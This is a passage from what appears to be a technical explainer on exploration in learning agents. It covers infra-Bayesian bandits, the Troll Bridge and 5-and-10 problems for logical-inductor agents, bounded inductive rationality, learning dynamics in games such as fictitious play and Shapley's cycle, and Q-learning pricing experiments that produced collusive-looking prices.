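The agent did learn in a second experiment, where the rewards did not depend on its policy. One of two arms gave a reward of 1 with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3. In a "risky" world, the better arm also sometimes carried a penalty of 1,000. The Bayesian agents assigned a probability to the world being risky, but the infra-Bayesian agent did not.

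| Share of risky worlds | Agent | Median regret |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, expecting 99% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, expecting 1% | 609.6 |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 39.6 |
| 1% | Bayesian, expecting 1% | 0.4 |

The Bayesian agents in the table are greedy. When nearly all worlds were risky, the infra-Bayesian agent only matched the greedy agent with accurate expectations. Its median regret was lower than that of a Bayesian agent that had the same accurate expectations but explored by Thompson sampling (28.8), and far lower than that of Bayesian agents with badly mistaken expectations. When nearly all worlds were safe, the infra-Bayesian agent's regret was about a hundred times that of a greedy Bayesian agent that expected this. Judging by the figures, each run lasted 100 rounds, and always pulling the worse arm in a safe world would give a regret of 40, so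 the infra-Bayesian agent hardly ever pulled the better arm.

Aryal and colleagues describe the agent as a proof of concept. It handles only problems with a single state, a finite number of outcomes and a small set of hypotheses, and its regret still grows in proportion to the number of rounds. Neither experiment required the agent to learn how a predictor responds to its policy.

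## What if exploratory actions are treated differently from deliberate ones?

In the problems so far, an action gave the same reward in a given round whether the learner picked it at random or because it had the highest estimated reward. Now suppose a troll guards a bridge. If the learner crosses because crossing has the higher estimate, it gets 10. If it crosses because it picked at random, the troll blows up the bridge and the learner gets −10. If it stays, it gets 0. This is a simplified bandit version of the problem in Abram Demski's essay *Troll Bridge*.

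An epsilon-greedy learner that starts with a low estimate for crossing, say −1, crosses only on random picks. Each random crossing gives a reward of −10, so the estimate falls towards −10 and the learner never crosses deliberately. With ε = 1/*t*, it meets both GLIE conditions and tries crossing infinitely often, but its long-run average is still 0 per round, when it could have averaged nearly 10.

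A learner that starts with an estimate of 10 usually does well, because each deliberate crossing earns a reward of 10 and an occasional explosion hardly lowers the average. With ε fixed at 0.1, it averages 8.5 per round. But if early explosions reduce its total reward from crossing to zero, it never crosses deliberately again. The probability of this is 1/18 if the initial estimate counts as one observation and the learner stays when the estimates are tied.

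The convergence theorems assume that exploratory samples are representative of deliberate choices. The pessimistic learner has plenty of samples, but their average measures the reward for random crossings, not deliberate ones. A medical trial that assigned patients at random would have the same fault if the therapy worked only for patients who believed in it enough to choose it. Bell and colleagues' theorem that a settled policy must be ratifiable does not help either, because always staying and always crossing are both ratifiable here.

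Other ways of exploring are open to the same attack. *Musings on Exploration* (2018) points out that if a rule adds a bonus for the information an action would bring, a troll can blow up the bridge whenever the bonus for crossing is high. The post exempts Thompson sampling, which has no separate exploration step, but a reply objects that Thompson sampling still randomises its beliefs. The author concedes that a troll could punish any crossing that is not the highest-ranked action. The post concludes that the problem is unfair to learners because it takes away the randomised experiments they need to learn what causes what.

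### False beliefs about an untaken action

A related problem came up in agent foundations, the mathematical study of idealised decision-makers. Some of these agents choose by considering what would happen if they took each action, including ones they will almost certainly not take.

Their beliefs can come from a logical inductor, an algorithm that Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016) present in *Logical Induction*. It assigns probabilities to mathematical statements, such as claims about the output of a long computation, and refines them over time. It works like a market whose traders are programs that buy and sell shares in statements. A share pays $1 if its statement is true, and its price serves as the statement's probability. Since the agent is also a program, "this agent takes the $10" is one of the statements the traders can buy and sell shares in.

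In the 5-and-10 problem, an agent chooses between a $5 note and a $10 note by taking whichever has the higher expected value, conditional on taking it. Garrabrant (2017), in *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory*, describes how such an agent could take the $5 every day. Suppose one trader starts with most of the market's wealth and bets that the agent will get nothing if it takes the $10. The agent relies on the market price, so it takes the $5. This voids the bet, which was conditional on taking the $10, so the trader gets its money back and makes the same bet the next day. A greedy bandit learner can get stuck on the worse arm in much the same way.

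*Passing Troll Bridge* (2018) identifies a gap in this construction. Once somebody proves that taking the $10 yields $10, other traders can bet on that statement without limit and overwhelm the wealthy trader. The post still suggests that a standard logical inductor might settle on either note, depending on the order in which proofs arrive.

Forced exploration removes the false belief. Garrabrant's modified agent takes an action whenever the market's probability for that action is below ε. The market's probability that the agent will take the $10 then can't converge to zero, and bets about the $10 get settled. If the wealthy trader stakes $1 a day and the agent explores the $10 on 1 per cent of days, the trader loses about $1 every 100 days until it runs out of money. The agent ends up taking the $10 on all but a fraction ε of days.

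### Exploring on a vanishing share of days

With ε fixed, the agent keeps losing reward to exploration. *Density Zero Exploration* (2017), which presents an idea of Garrabrant's, looks for an exploration rate that falls to zero but still bankrupts any trader who keeps a good action from being tried. A probability of 2^−*n*^ on day *n* falls too fast, because the trader from the last example would lose only $1 on average over all time. With probability 1/*n*, the trader's expected losses grow without limit, as in the Borel–Cantelli argument for bandits, although a trader with $100 would last for about 10^43^ days.

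A trader can get around the 1/*n* schedule by interfering only on days 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on. The exploration probabilities on those days add up to 2, so the trader loses $2 on average and can spoil the agent's choice on infinitely many days. If those are the days when the choice matters most, the agent does badly.

The repair gives every such set of days its own supply of exploration. The designer assigns a positive weight *p*(*X*) to each set of days *X* that an efficient program can recognise, with the weights adding up to 1. On day *n*, the agent explores with probability

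$$\sum_{X\ni n}\frac{p(X)}{k_X(n)},$$

where *k*~X~(*n*) is the position of day *n* in the set *X*, so that day 8 is fourth among the powers of two. Within any one set, the terms *p*(*X*)/1, *p*(*X*)/2, *p*(*X*)/3, … add up to infinity. The total probability for a single day still tends to zero, because every day comes later and later in each set that contains it. Traders in the market are efficient programs too, so they can't pick out a set that the scheme has missed.

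The scheme works only in the very long run. If the powers of two have a weight of 0.01, the supply for that set produces one exploratory action on average only after about 10^43^ powers of two. Rare exploration also makes conditional estimates less reliable. *Musings on Exploration* cites a theorem in which the error is inversely proportional to the probability of the condition, so an error of 0.001 could become 0.1 for an action with a probability of 1 per cent.

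### When feedback comes late

The agent's exploration comes from a deterministic program that only looks random, so we need to prove that it happens infinitely often. The obvious proof uses a trader who sells shares in "the agent explores today" every day. If the agent explored only finitely often, the trader would collect about 1/*n* per share on day *n*, pay out only finitely many times, and make unlimited money. No trader can do this against a logical inductor, so the agent must keep exploring.

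*A Difficulty With Density-Zero Exploration* (2018) shows how long delays can make this proof fail. Suppose the market learns whether the agent explored on day *n* only on day 2*n*. After a million days, the trader has collected about $14 but could still owe $500,000 on unsettled shares, and this possible debt grows without limit. A trader that waits for each sale to settle before making the next can sell only on days 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, and earns no more than $2.

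An update to the post withdraws the objection for cases where a computable limit on the delay is known. The cautious trader can then work out in advance which days it will sell on. Those days form a recognisable set, and density-zero exploration provides a separate supply of exploration for that set, so the prices on those days add up to infinity after all. If no such set of days with timely feedback exists, the original argument still applies. It is an objection to one method of proof, and the post's author expected exploration to continue anyway.

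### Predictors that cannot see exploration

The troll causes trouble by detecting exploration, but exploration can also mislead an agent when a predictor fails to detect it. In *Two Major Obstacles*, Garrabrant changes the 5-and-10 problem so that the agent gets the note it takes plus a bonus of $100 multiplied by the market's probability that it will take the $5. An agent that takes the $5 on 99 per cent of days gets about $104 a day, while one that takes the $10 that often gets about $11.

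The agent still learns to take the $10. The market doesn't know on which days the agent will explore, so the bonus is the same whichever note the agent takes when it explores. On any given day, the $10 therefore pays $5 more. As in the Newcomb bandit of the last section, the agent learns the effect of a rare deviation that nobody expected, which is little evidence of what would happen if it deviated every day.

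A predictor powerful enough to foresee each exploratory action would remove this problem. The agent would then get the $100 when it explored by taking the $5, but not when it explored by taking the $10, so it would learn to take the $5. In Agent Simulates Predictor, a version of Newcomb's problem, the predictor has less computing power than the agent and can't foresee its pseudo-random picks. An agent that usually takes one box therefore finds the opaque box full whenever it explores by taking both. The agent learns to take both boxes, the predictor comes to expect this, and the opaque box is then empty.

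### A proof against crossing

Demski thinks the example of a reinforcement learner that keeps getting blown up misses the point of Troll Bridge. He sees nothing wrong with the learner's reasoning, since anyone would stop putting a hand in the fire after getting burned every time. The learner also crosses if its initial estimate of the value of crossing is high enough. His essay, based on results by Sam Eisenstat, is about agents that reason logically and refuse to cross regardless of their initial beliefs.

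In the original version, the agent takes the action with the highest reward it can prove. The troll blows up the bridge if the agent crosses because its logic is inconsistent, meaning that it can prove a contradiction. The payoffs are again 10, 0 and −10. The agent can reason as follows:

1. Suppose I can prove that crossing pays −10, and I cross anyway.
2. I would cross only if I had also proved that crossing pays some other amount.
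3. My logic would then be inconsistent, so the troll would blow up the bridge and crossing would pay −10.
4. Therefore, if I can prove that crossing pays −10, crossing does pay −10.

According to Löb's theorem, a logical system that can prove "if this statement is provable, then it is true" can also prove the statement itself. The agent therefore proves that crossing yields −10 and does not cross, even if its logic is consistent and the bridge would have held.

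Demski finds it understandable that an agent that acts only on proofs refuses to cross, since it can't prove its own logic consistent. He is more troubled by a version in which the agent weighs probabilities. That agent should be able to accept a small risk of an explosion for a reward of 10, but a similar argument makes it certain that crossing ends badly. It would refuse to cross even if the penalty for an explosion were only 0.000001.

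Experience doesn't necessarily help such an agent. If it explores at random, the troll can count random crossings as foolish too, and much the same proof still works. Demski claims that an exploring agent with a logical inductor could cross safely for a long time, collecting 10 on each deliberate crossing, then find the proof and stop crossing.

*Passing Troll Bridge* examines this claim more closely. A logical inductor whose probabilities jump to 100 per cent as soon as a proof appears probably does stop crossing, and a standard one appears able to stop too. The post then limits how many shares a trader may buy at a time, so a proof that crossing is bad no longer guarantees that the agent will believe it. This breaks step 4 of the argument. With suitable initial traders, the modified agent seems to keep crossing, though one step of the proof is missing and the post calls the fix "horribly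 hacky". In *My Current Take on Counterfactuals* (2021), Demski still finds the problem worrying for agents that evaluate an action by supposing that they have taken it, but he thinks there appear to be ways to avoid it.

### Is forced exploration a hack?

In a bandit, an exploratory pull can be worthwhile because it improves later choices. In a one-off choice there are no later choices to improve, and the agent explores only so that "what would happen if I took the other note?" has a well-defined answer. Critics consider this a hack. They argue that an agent that has not finished thinking is already unsure what it will do, and that a good theory should rely on that uncertainty alone. Others agree that it is a hack but accept it for now, because they think how an agent keeps an open mind is a separate question from how it should reason about actions it doesn't take.

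*Musings on Exploration* objects mainly that exploring for ever guarantees a catastrophe if some mistakes are irreversible, as with the traps described earlier. The post also objects that these agents judge each round by its own reward, so they can't represent a trap at all. Suppose one action pays 0.6 every round, while another pays 1 once and reduces every later reward to 0. The second action looks better in the round when the agent takes it, and in each later round the agent is doing as well as it still can. The post favours exploring only when the agent expects the information to gain it more reward over its whole future than the exploration loses. It predicts that an agent able to rewrite itself would remove its exploration step. A reply disputes this, arguing that an agent that understood why it needed exploration would have a reason to keep it.

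Another reply suggests that simpler agents could do most of the exploring. A very powerful agent facing the 5-and-10 problem could simulate a smaller agent in the same position and learn from what happens when the smaller agent explores. The post's author answers that the standard design still makes the powerful agent explore infinitely often. In *Training Garrabrant inductors to predict counterfactuals*, Benson-Tilsen sketches a scheme in which traders earn money by predicting what followed earlier agents' actions. The current agent uses their predictions to compare its own options. He expects that false beliefs about untaken actions would probably survive in this scheme too.

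### Hypotheses that bid for control

Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023), in *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, do without random exploration. Their agent faces a series of decisions with rewards between 0 and 1. It considers a list of hypotheses, such as all programs that run within some time limit. In each round, every hypothesis recommends an option and promises a reward. The agent chooses an option and states its own estimate of the reward. To count as rational, it must meet two conditions:

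- In the long run, its estimates must not exceed its actual rewards on average.
- If a hypothesis keeps promising more than the agent's own estimate, the agent must have tested it by following its recommendation, and the tests must justify rejecting it.

To justify rejection, the agent adds up the differences between reward and promise over its tests of the hypothesis:

$$\text{record}_T=\sum_{t\in M,\;t\le T}(\text{reward}_t-\text{promise}_t),$$

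where *M* is the set of test rounds. If the hypothesis promises more than the agent's estimate infinitely often, its record must fall towards minus infinity over the rounds in which the agent rejects it. This requires infinitely many tests.

An auction produces an agent of this kind. Each hypothesis has some wealth and bids the reward it predicts, or all its wealth if that is less. The agent follows the highest bidder and adopts the winning bid as its estimate. The winner pays its bid and receives the reward, so a hypothesis that predicts too much loses money. Every hypothesis also gets an allowance, for example 1/(*n* *i*²) in round *n* for hypothesis number *i*. Each hypothesis's allowances add up without limit over time, so it can always eventually afford another test. But the allowances in round *n* total less than 1.65/*n*, so the average overestimate they cause tends to zero.

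In the 5-and-10 problem, with rewards of 0.5 and 1, a hypothesis that underestimates the $10 can't prevent others from recommending it. Once a hypothesis that recommends the $10 and promises 1 has saved slightly more than 0.5, it outbids one that promises 0.5 for the $5. It then receives 1, so its wealth grows and it keeps winning. But saving enough could take a long time. With the allowance above, and if no other hypothesis bids more than 0.5, it first wins after about 50 rounds if it is third on the list, 150,000 if fifth, and 3 × 10^21^ if tenth.

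The auction would also get the agent across the simplified troll bridge, since no random step triggers the explosion. But a troll could still keep the agent from ever learning to cross by blowing up the bridge whenever a hypothesis paid for its winning bid out of its allowance.

### What the auction guarantees

Oesterheld and colleagues prove that if some easily identified option always gives a reward of at least *L* when the agent takes it, the agent's average reward is at least *L* in the long run. The agent therefore learns to take the $10, and to take one box in Newcomb's problem. If an option's rewards are random, or unpredictable with the agent's computing power, the agent averages at least their mean. If each round offers a choice between 0.6 and a distant binary digit of π, the agent learns to take the 0.6, because the digits average 0.5.

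They do not require low regret, because an agent can sometimes reduce its regret by earning less. In their variant of Newcomb's problem, an agent that one-boxes with probability *p* earns

$$\frac14+\frac p2+\frac{p(1-p)}4$$

on average and has a regret of *p*²/4. Always one-boxing earns 0.75 with a regret of 0.25, while always two-boxing earns 0.25 with no regret.

The promises protect the agent from unrepresentative tests. Suppose the two options are worth 0.3 and 0.4 in half of all rounds, and 0.6 and 0.9 in the rest. If the agent tested "take the larger" only in poor rounds and "take the smaller" only in rich ones, the rules would average 0.4 and 0.6, and the worse rule would look better. But "take the larger" can promise 0.4 in poor rounds and 0.9 in rich ones, and it keeps both promises however the agent selects its tests. Testing at random would also solve this, but Oesterheld and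 colleagues want a theory that doesn't require the agent to have randomness that its environment cannot predict.

These guarantees hold only in the limit and only relative to the chosen list of hypotheses. The agent also needs slightly more computing time than its hypotheses. Otherwise, a hypothesis could calculate what the agent was about to do, recommend a different action and predict a reward of 1 for it, and the agent would never test that prediction.

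The agent judges each decision by its immediate reward, so it has no protection against traps. Auctioning longer plans creates another problem. Suppose a plan yields a reward of 15 or 5, depending on a coin toss halfway through, for an average of 10. If the original bidder must sell to anyone who offers slightly more than 10, a rival can buy the plan after a good toss and leave it alone after a bad one. The original bidder then gets only about 7.5 on average, so it will no longer bid 10, and the agent may choose a worse plan.

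## What happens when the rewards come from other learners?

Two cafés on the same street each try out prices and keep whichever has earned them the most. A price of £3 that filled one café last month may leave it half empty this month because the other has learned to charge £2.80, even though neither is trying to mislead the other. Each learner's rewards depend on the other's policy, so the rewards drift for as long as the other is still learning.

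Leslie and Collins (2002) point out in *Convergent Multiple-Timescales Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Normal Form Games* that the standard guarantee for value estimates then no longer applies. But the learners can slow this drift by all changing their policies more and more slowly, which may give each one time to keep up with the others.

If the learners do settle, the natural place for them to do so is a Nash equilibrium, a set of policies in which each player's policy is a best response to the others'. Every finite game has at least one if players may choose at random. In matching pennies, two players each show heads or tails, and one wins if the coins match while the other wins if they differ. The only equilibrium is for both players to choose heads or tails with equal probability.

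### Fictitious play

The oldest model of learning in games is fictitious play, which George Brown proposed in 1951. Each player counts how often the opponent has taken each action, treats those shares as the opponent's policy, and plays a best response. If *σ*~n~ stands for the shares after *n* rounds and *b*(*σ*~n~) for the best responses to them, then

$$\sigma_{n+1}=\sigma_n+\frac{1}{n+1}\big(b(\sigma_n)-\sigma_n\big).$$

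The players know their own payoffs and see each other's actions, so they don't need to explore. But each assumes the opponent's policy is fixed, which is false while both are learning.

If the shares converge, their limit must be an equilibrium, for the same reason that a settled policy must be ratifiable. A player eventually stops using any action that is not a best response to the opponent's limiting shares, so that action's share falls to zero.

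Players can do very badly even when their shares converge. Suppose two friends choose each evening between bars A and B, and each gets 1 if they meet. One starts with counts of 1 for A and 1.5 for B, and the other with 1.5 for A and 1 for B. The first friend goes to B and the second to A. Each then updates, expects the other to return to the same bar, and goes there the next evening, so they keep swapping bars and never meet. Their shares converge to one half for each bar. This is an equilibrium that would earn each friend an average of 1/2 per evening if they chose independently, but they earn nothing.

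Leslie and Collins (2004), in *Generalised weakened fictitious play*, list three classes of games in which the shares always converge to the set of equilibria:

- two-player zero-sum games;
- potential games, where a single function (the potential) rises or falls by the same amount as a player's own payoff whenever that player alone changes action;
- two-player games in which one player has only two actions, leaving aside special cases such as exact ties between payoffs.

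A potential helps because any player who improves its own payoff also raises a single function shared by all players. In a finite game, players who take turns improving must therefore eventually reach a point where none of them can improve by changing only its own action.

### Shapley's cycle

Lloyd Shapley showed in the 1960s that fictitious play can fail to converge even when each player has only three actions. In his game, the row player wants to match the column player, who wants to be one action ahead. Each cell gives the row player's payoff, then the column player's.

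| | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **2** | 0, 0 | 1, 0 | 0, 1 |
| **3** | 0, 1 | 0, 0 | 1, 0 |

In the only equilibrium, both players choose each action a third of the time and earn 1/3 on average.

Suppose both players start with action 1 and change action only when another looks strictly better. The row player played action 1 in round 1, so the column player moves to action 2 in round 2. The column player has then played each of the two actions once, so the row player stays with action 1 in round 3. The column player plays action 2 again in that round, and the row player switches to it in round 4. By then the row player has played action 1 three times, so the column player stays with action 2 until the row player has played action 2 more often than action 1, and moves to action 3 in round 8.

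| Rounds | Row plays | Column plays | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2–3 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 4–7 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| 8–14 | 2 | 3 | 7 |
| 15–26 | 3 | 3 | 12 |
| 27–45 | 3 | 1 | 19 |
| 46–74 | 1 | 1 | 29 |

Each run eventually lasts about 1.47 times as long as the one before, because both players have belief inertia and must outweigh more old observations each time. A full cycle takes about ten times as long as the previous one. The shares therefore keep swinging and never settle at one third.

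The players are not worse off for it. One of them earns 1 in every round, so their combined reward is 1 per round, compared with 2/3 at the equilibrium. In the long run, each player's average reward stays between about 0.41 and 0.59.

Adding random choice doesn't necessarily stop the cycling. Leslie and Collins report that for some forms of smoothed best response in this game, the equilibrium is unstable, so smoothed fictitious play almost surely does not converge to it. They fix this by letting the players learn at very different speeds. The slower player then changes so gradually that the faster one has already adapted to it. They prove that this works in Shapley's game, in a matching game with several players that causes similar problems, and in two-player games that are either zero-sum or give both players the same reward.

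Hart and Mas-Colell proved in 2003 that if each player adjusts smoothly and without using the others' payoffs, no rule leads play to equilibrium in every game. Rules that add randomness and remember recent play can avoid this failure.

### Learning from rewards alone

A café owner setting prices may not know how demand responds to them, or even that a competitor exists. In individual Q-learning, each player treats its own actions as the arms of a bandit and chooses among them by softmax. Leslie and Collins prove in *Individual Q-learning in normal form games* that the players' policies converge in two-player games that are zero-sum or give both players the same reward. A 2024 paper, *Generalized Individual Q-learning for Polymatrix Games*, extends this result to zero-sum and potential games in which many players each play a two-player game with each of their neighbours.

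At a fixed temperature, the limit is a "Nash distribution", in which each player's policy is the softmax response to the others', and not an exact equilibrium. Take a game that Leslie and Collins use as a test:

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Up** | 2, 0 | 0, 1 |
| **Down** | 0, 2 | 1, 0 |

At the equilibrium, the column player chooses Left a third of the time. It would choose Left 52 per cent of the time at a temperature of 1, and about 36 per cent at 0.1.

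Lowering the temperature to zero over time removes this error. Leslie and Collins prove convergence to equilibrium in the three classes of games listed above for a broad family of rules, which they call generalised weakened fictitious play. These rules let a player choose a response slightly worse than the best, as long as the shortfall tends to zero, however slowly. They also let the player weight recent observations more heavily, and they allow random errors that average out. The family includes fictitious play with softmax choices and a temperature that falls to zero.

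They then build a learner of this kind that sees only its own rewards. It keeps both estimates and a policy, which it moves slowly towards the softmax response to the estimates. The temperature after *n* rounds is the gap between the highest and lowest estimates divided by *ρ* ln *n*, a version of the schedule that Singh and colleagues used for a single learner. With *m* actions, each action's probability eventually stays above 1/(*m* *n*^*ρ*^).

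For one learner with fixed rewards, *ρ* = 1 reduces exploration slowly enough. With several learners, the proof requires *ρ* to be less than 1/2. If a learner tries an action only once in *n*^*ρ*^ rounds, its estimate for that action goes uncorrected for that long while the other players' policies keep changing. The estimates can track those changes only if they are small compared with the estimates' own steps. With two actions and *ρ* just below 1/2, the learner would try each action at least about 1,000 times in a million rounds, compared with about seven random tries under ε = 1/*t*. Keeping *ρ* below 1/2 is sufficient, but schedules that reduce exploration faster might also work.

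In their simulation of the test game, *ρ* was only 0.1. The two policies spiralled in towards the equilibrium over ten million rounds, but at the end each action was still guaranteed a probability of about 10 per cent.

Similar results hold for games with states. According to *Independent Learning in Stochastic Games* (2021), two players get near an equilibrium if they keep the temperature fixed, and could reach an exact one if they lower it to zero at a suitable rate.

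### Which equilibrium do they reach?

*Dynamics of Boltzmann Q-Learning in Two-Player Two-Action Games* (Kianercy and Galstyan, 2011) studies two softmax learners in the limit of very small steps, where noise averages out. With two actions each, their policies converge at any fixed temperature above zero. They converge because exploration shrinks any region of possible policies over time, when measured in suitable coordinates, which rules out a permanent cycle. Without exploration, the regions keep their size, so the players can cycle forever.

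Learners may have several points they can converge to. If the two friends each get a reward of 1 for meeting and 0 otherwise, the equations give a critical temperature of 0.5. Above that temperature, both always end up choosing at random, while below it they settle on mostly A or mostly B, depending on their initial preferences. They choose the bar they settled on 86 per cent of the time at a temperature of 0.4, and about 99 per cent at 0.2.

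When two equilibria have unequal payoffs, slow cooling can lead both learners to the worse one. Suppose two hunters each choose between a stag and a hare. A stag is worth 4 to each hunter if both hunt it, and nothing to one who hunts it alone. A hare is worth 3 whatever the other hunter does.

At a high temperature, both hunters choose almost at random. Against a random partner, the stag is worth 2 on average and the hare 3, so both slightly favour the hare, which makes the stag even less attractive. As the temperature falls, both end up hunting hares, though they would earn more if they hunted the stag together. The outcome depends on which action does better against a partner who is still exploring.

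Larger games can behave much less predictably. In *Asymptotic Extinction in Large Coordination Games* (2025), Chan, de Keijzer and colleagues study Q-learning in games with randomly drawn payoffs. At a high enough exploration rate, play always converges to the same point. Below a critical rate, play converges to one of several points if the players' interests are aligned, sometimes cycles if their payoffs are unrelated, and behaves chaotically if their interests conflict. (Two-player games that are exactly zero-sum are an exception, by the theorems above.) The critical rate rises with the number of players and with how closely their payoffs agree. Learners whose exploration fades will eventually fall below it.

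### Log-linear learning

In 1993, the economist Lawrence Blume studied a rule, now usually called log-linear learning, that allows a precise prediction in potential games. In each round, one player chosen at random can revise its action. It chooses by softmax, using the reward each of its actions would bring if the other players kept theirs.

When one player changes action, the potential *φ* changes by the same amount as that player's payoff. The group therefore behaves like a single process searching for the highest potential. At a fixed temperature τ, the share of time it spends in each combination of actions *a* is proportional to exp(*φ*(*a*)/τ). In the hunting game, the potential is 1 if both hunt the stag, 3 if both hunt hares and 0 otherwise.

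| Temperature | Both hunt the stag | Both hunt hares |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11% | 81% |
| 0.5 | 1.8% | 97.7% |

If the temperature falls slowly enough to satisfy the condition in Hajek's theorem, the probability that the players are at the highest potential tends to one. They would again hunt hares, because the potential measures what players gain by switching alone, not how well off they are together. If all players receive the same reward, that reward is itself a potential, so the rule finds the best outcome.

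The prediction depends on players revising one at a time. Suppose both friends revise every evening. When they are in different bars, each tends to move to the other's bar, so they swap. They meet again only if one makes a mistake, and once together, they separate only if one makes a mistake. These mistakes are equally likely, so the friends spend half of all evenings apart, however low the temperature. If they took turns, that share would fall to zero as the temperature fell.

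A player must also know what rewards its other actions would have produced, and a learner that sees only the reward for the action it took lacks this information. In a game without a potential function, such as Shapley's, the group has no common function to maximise.

### Holding policies still

If the problem is that all the players change their policies at once, they can agree to change them only at set times. Arslan and Yüksel (2015), in *Decentralized Q-Learning for Stochastic Teams and Games*, divide the run into long phases. During a phase, each player keeps its policy fixed apart from some random exploration, so each faces an ordinary Markov decision process and can estimate its Q-values by Q-learning. At the end of the phase, a player whose policy already looks like a best reply keeps it. Any other player switches to a best reply with some probability and otherwise keeps its current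 policy.

This reluctance to switch, which they call inertia, prevents endless swapping. If the two friends are in different bars and each switches with probability 1/2, there is a 1/2 chance in each phase that exactly one of them moves, so they meet after two phases on average. Once they meet, neither has a reason to move.

The method works in weakly acyclic games. In these games, the players can reach an equilibrium from any combination of deterministic policies through a sequence of switches, in which one player at a time moves to a best reply that is strictly better than its current policy. The players may cycle, but random inertia gives them a positive chance of following such a sequence. Since that chance never falls below a fixed minimum, they eventually reach an equilibrium with probability one if their estimates are accurate. If they learn the estimates from data, they reach an equilibrium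 with probability as close to one as desired, provided that phases are long enough and the exploration rate is below a critical value.

Players do not have to see each other's actions or know that anyone else exists. *Unsynchronized Decentralized Q-Learning* (2023) shows that the phases do not have to start and end together either, again with the help of inertia.

Teams, whose members all have the same reward, are weakly acyclic, but the method may leave a team at an equilibrium that is not its best outcome. If one bar were worth 2 to both friends and the other 1, they could settle at the worse one. *Decentralized Learning for Optimality in Stochastic Dynamic Teams and Games* (2019) presents a version that guarantees the team optimum.

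Shapley's game is not weakly acyclic. No cell is an equilibrium, and from any of the six cells where someone earns 1, the best replies lead around the cycle. In general games, the players end up within a certain minimal set of policies but may keep cycling inside it.

Players might do better if dissatisfied players did not always choose a best reply. In *Paths to Equilibrium in Games* (2024), Yongacoglu, Arslan and colleagues require only that a satisfied player, one who is already playing a best response, doesn't switch. Others may switch to anything. They prove that such a path to equilibrium exists from any starting point in every finite game without states. Their construction first makes as many players as possible dissatisfied. In Shapley's game, if both players choose action 1, the row player is satisfied and the column player is not. If the column player switches to 3, neither is satisfied,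 and both can jump to the even mixture, which is the equilibrium. Constructing the path requires knowing the equilibrium in advance, so the construction isn't a learning rule.

A much more powerful learner does not need restrictions on the game. In *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem*, Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein (2016) prove that agents using a form of Thompson sampling come as close as desired to equilibrium play in any computable environment, even an unknown one. These agents rely on an idealised device for predicting other agents, which a real computer can only approximate.

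### Phases with constant exploration

*Soft Decentralized Expected SARSA* (Martucci, Meylahn and colleagues, 2026) adapts the method of phases to players who never stop exploring. Each player follows epsilon-greedy with a fixed ε and learns with Expected SARSA, which averages over the actions the player might take next, including random ones. The players therefore look for the policies that are best given that everyone will keep making random picks. As a result, the method works for every ε between 0 and 1, not just small values.

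They also change policies gradually. At the end of a phase, a player moves the Q-values it acts on only a fraction α of the way toward the newly learned ones. Switching to a best reply may then take several phases, during which the other players must happen to keep their policies unchanged. This has positive probability, so the earlier argument still applies. In weakly acyclic games with long enough phases, the players are at an equilibrium of this restricted kind in every sufficiently late phase with probability as close to one as desired.

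The size of α can affect which equilibrium they reach. Martucci and colleagues show this in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, where each player earns more by defecting whatever the other does, but both earn more if both cooperate than if both defect. Each player remembers only whether both cooperated in the last round. For some payoffs, discount factors and exploration rates, there are two equilibria. In one, both players always defect, and in the other, both follow "grim trigger", cooperating after a round in which both cooperated and defecting otherwise.

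When α is small, an estimate moves steadily towards its target, so the gaps between the two actions' target values affect how soon a player's preference flips. Slowing the updates by lowering α can therefore either help or hurt cooperation, because it makes grim trigger more likely if those gaps favour it and constant defection more likely if they favour defection.

Even the grim-trigger equilibrium produces little cooperation if exploration never stops, according to a calculation that is not in the paper. With ε = 0.1, each player departs from its intended action 5 per cent of the time. Cooperation lasts about ten rounds on average and resumes only when both players cooperate by accident, which takes about 400 rounds. They would therefore cooperate in about 2.5 per cent of rounds.

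### Experiments with pricing

In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (2020), Calvano, Calzolari, Denicolò and Pastorello simulate two firms that sell similar products and delegate their prices to learners like these. Each firm uses Q-learning to choose among 15 prices, and the state is the two prices charged in the previous round. Each firm therefore has 225 states and 3,375 Q-values. The learners are not told to cooperate and cannot communicate.

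They explore with probability ε = exp(−*βt*) in round *t*. This probability falls exponentially, so exploration eventually stops, which violates the GLIE condition of infinite exploration. With *β* = 4 × 10^−6^, the value in the main example, a firm makes about 250,000 random picks over an infinite run, far more than ε = 1/*t* would produce over any realistic period. After five million rounds, the expected number still to come is about 0.0005.

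The firms usually settled on prices well above the competitive level. On a scale where 0 is the profit under competition and 1 is the profit if they priced as a single monopoly, they earned between about 0.7 and 0.9 on average, depending on the learning and exploration rates. To find out why prices stayed high, the researchers made one firm cut its price for a single round after learning had finished. The rival typically responded by cutting its own price, and both then returned to high prices over several rounds. The firm that cut first usually lost more profit than it gained.

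The test matters because prices can also stay high without any threat of punishment. Suppose two firms choose between a high and a low price and remember no past prices. Each earns 0.6 if both charge the high price and 0.2 if both charge the low one. If only one charges the low price, it earns 1 and the other earns nothing. Both now charge the high price, but they still value the low price at 0.2 because that is what they earned when both charged it. With a step size of 0.15, a firm would need five random undercuts before it preferred the low price. If exploration ends before then, both firms keep charging the high price, although either could earn more by undercutting.

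In *Artificial Intelligence: Can Seemingly Collusive Outcomes Be Avoided?*, Abada and Lambin (2023) simulate learners that buy, store and resell electricity with batteries. They find that outcomes that look collusive may come from too little exploration rather than from sophisticated strategies. The firms in the 2020 experiments reacted to price cuts, which is evidence that too little exploration was not the whole explanation there. But these reactions don't prove that either firm's strategy is the best response to the other's, since both firms stopped exploring long before they could have checked every alternative.

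Prices also depend on the update rule. *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithm Design, and Pricing* (Asker, Fershtman and Pakes, 2022) compares learners that update only their estimate for the price they charged with learners that also calculate what every other price would have earned. The first kind often ended up with high prices, while the second priced much more competitively. In the two-price example, a firm that made this calculation would discover after five rounds that undercutting is more profitable, without trying it.

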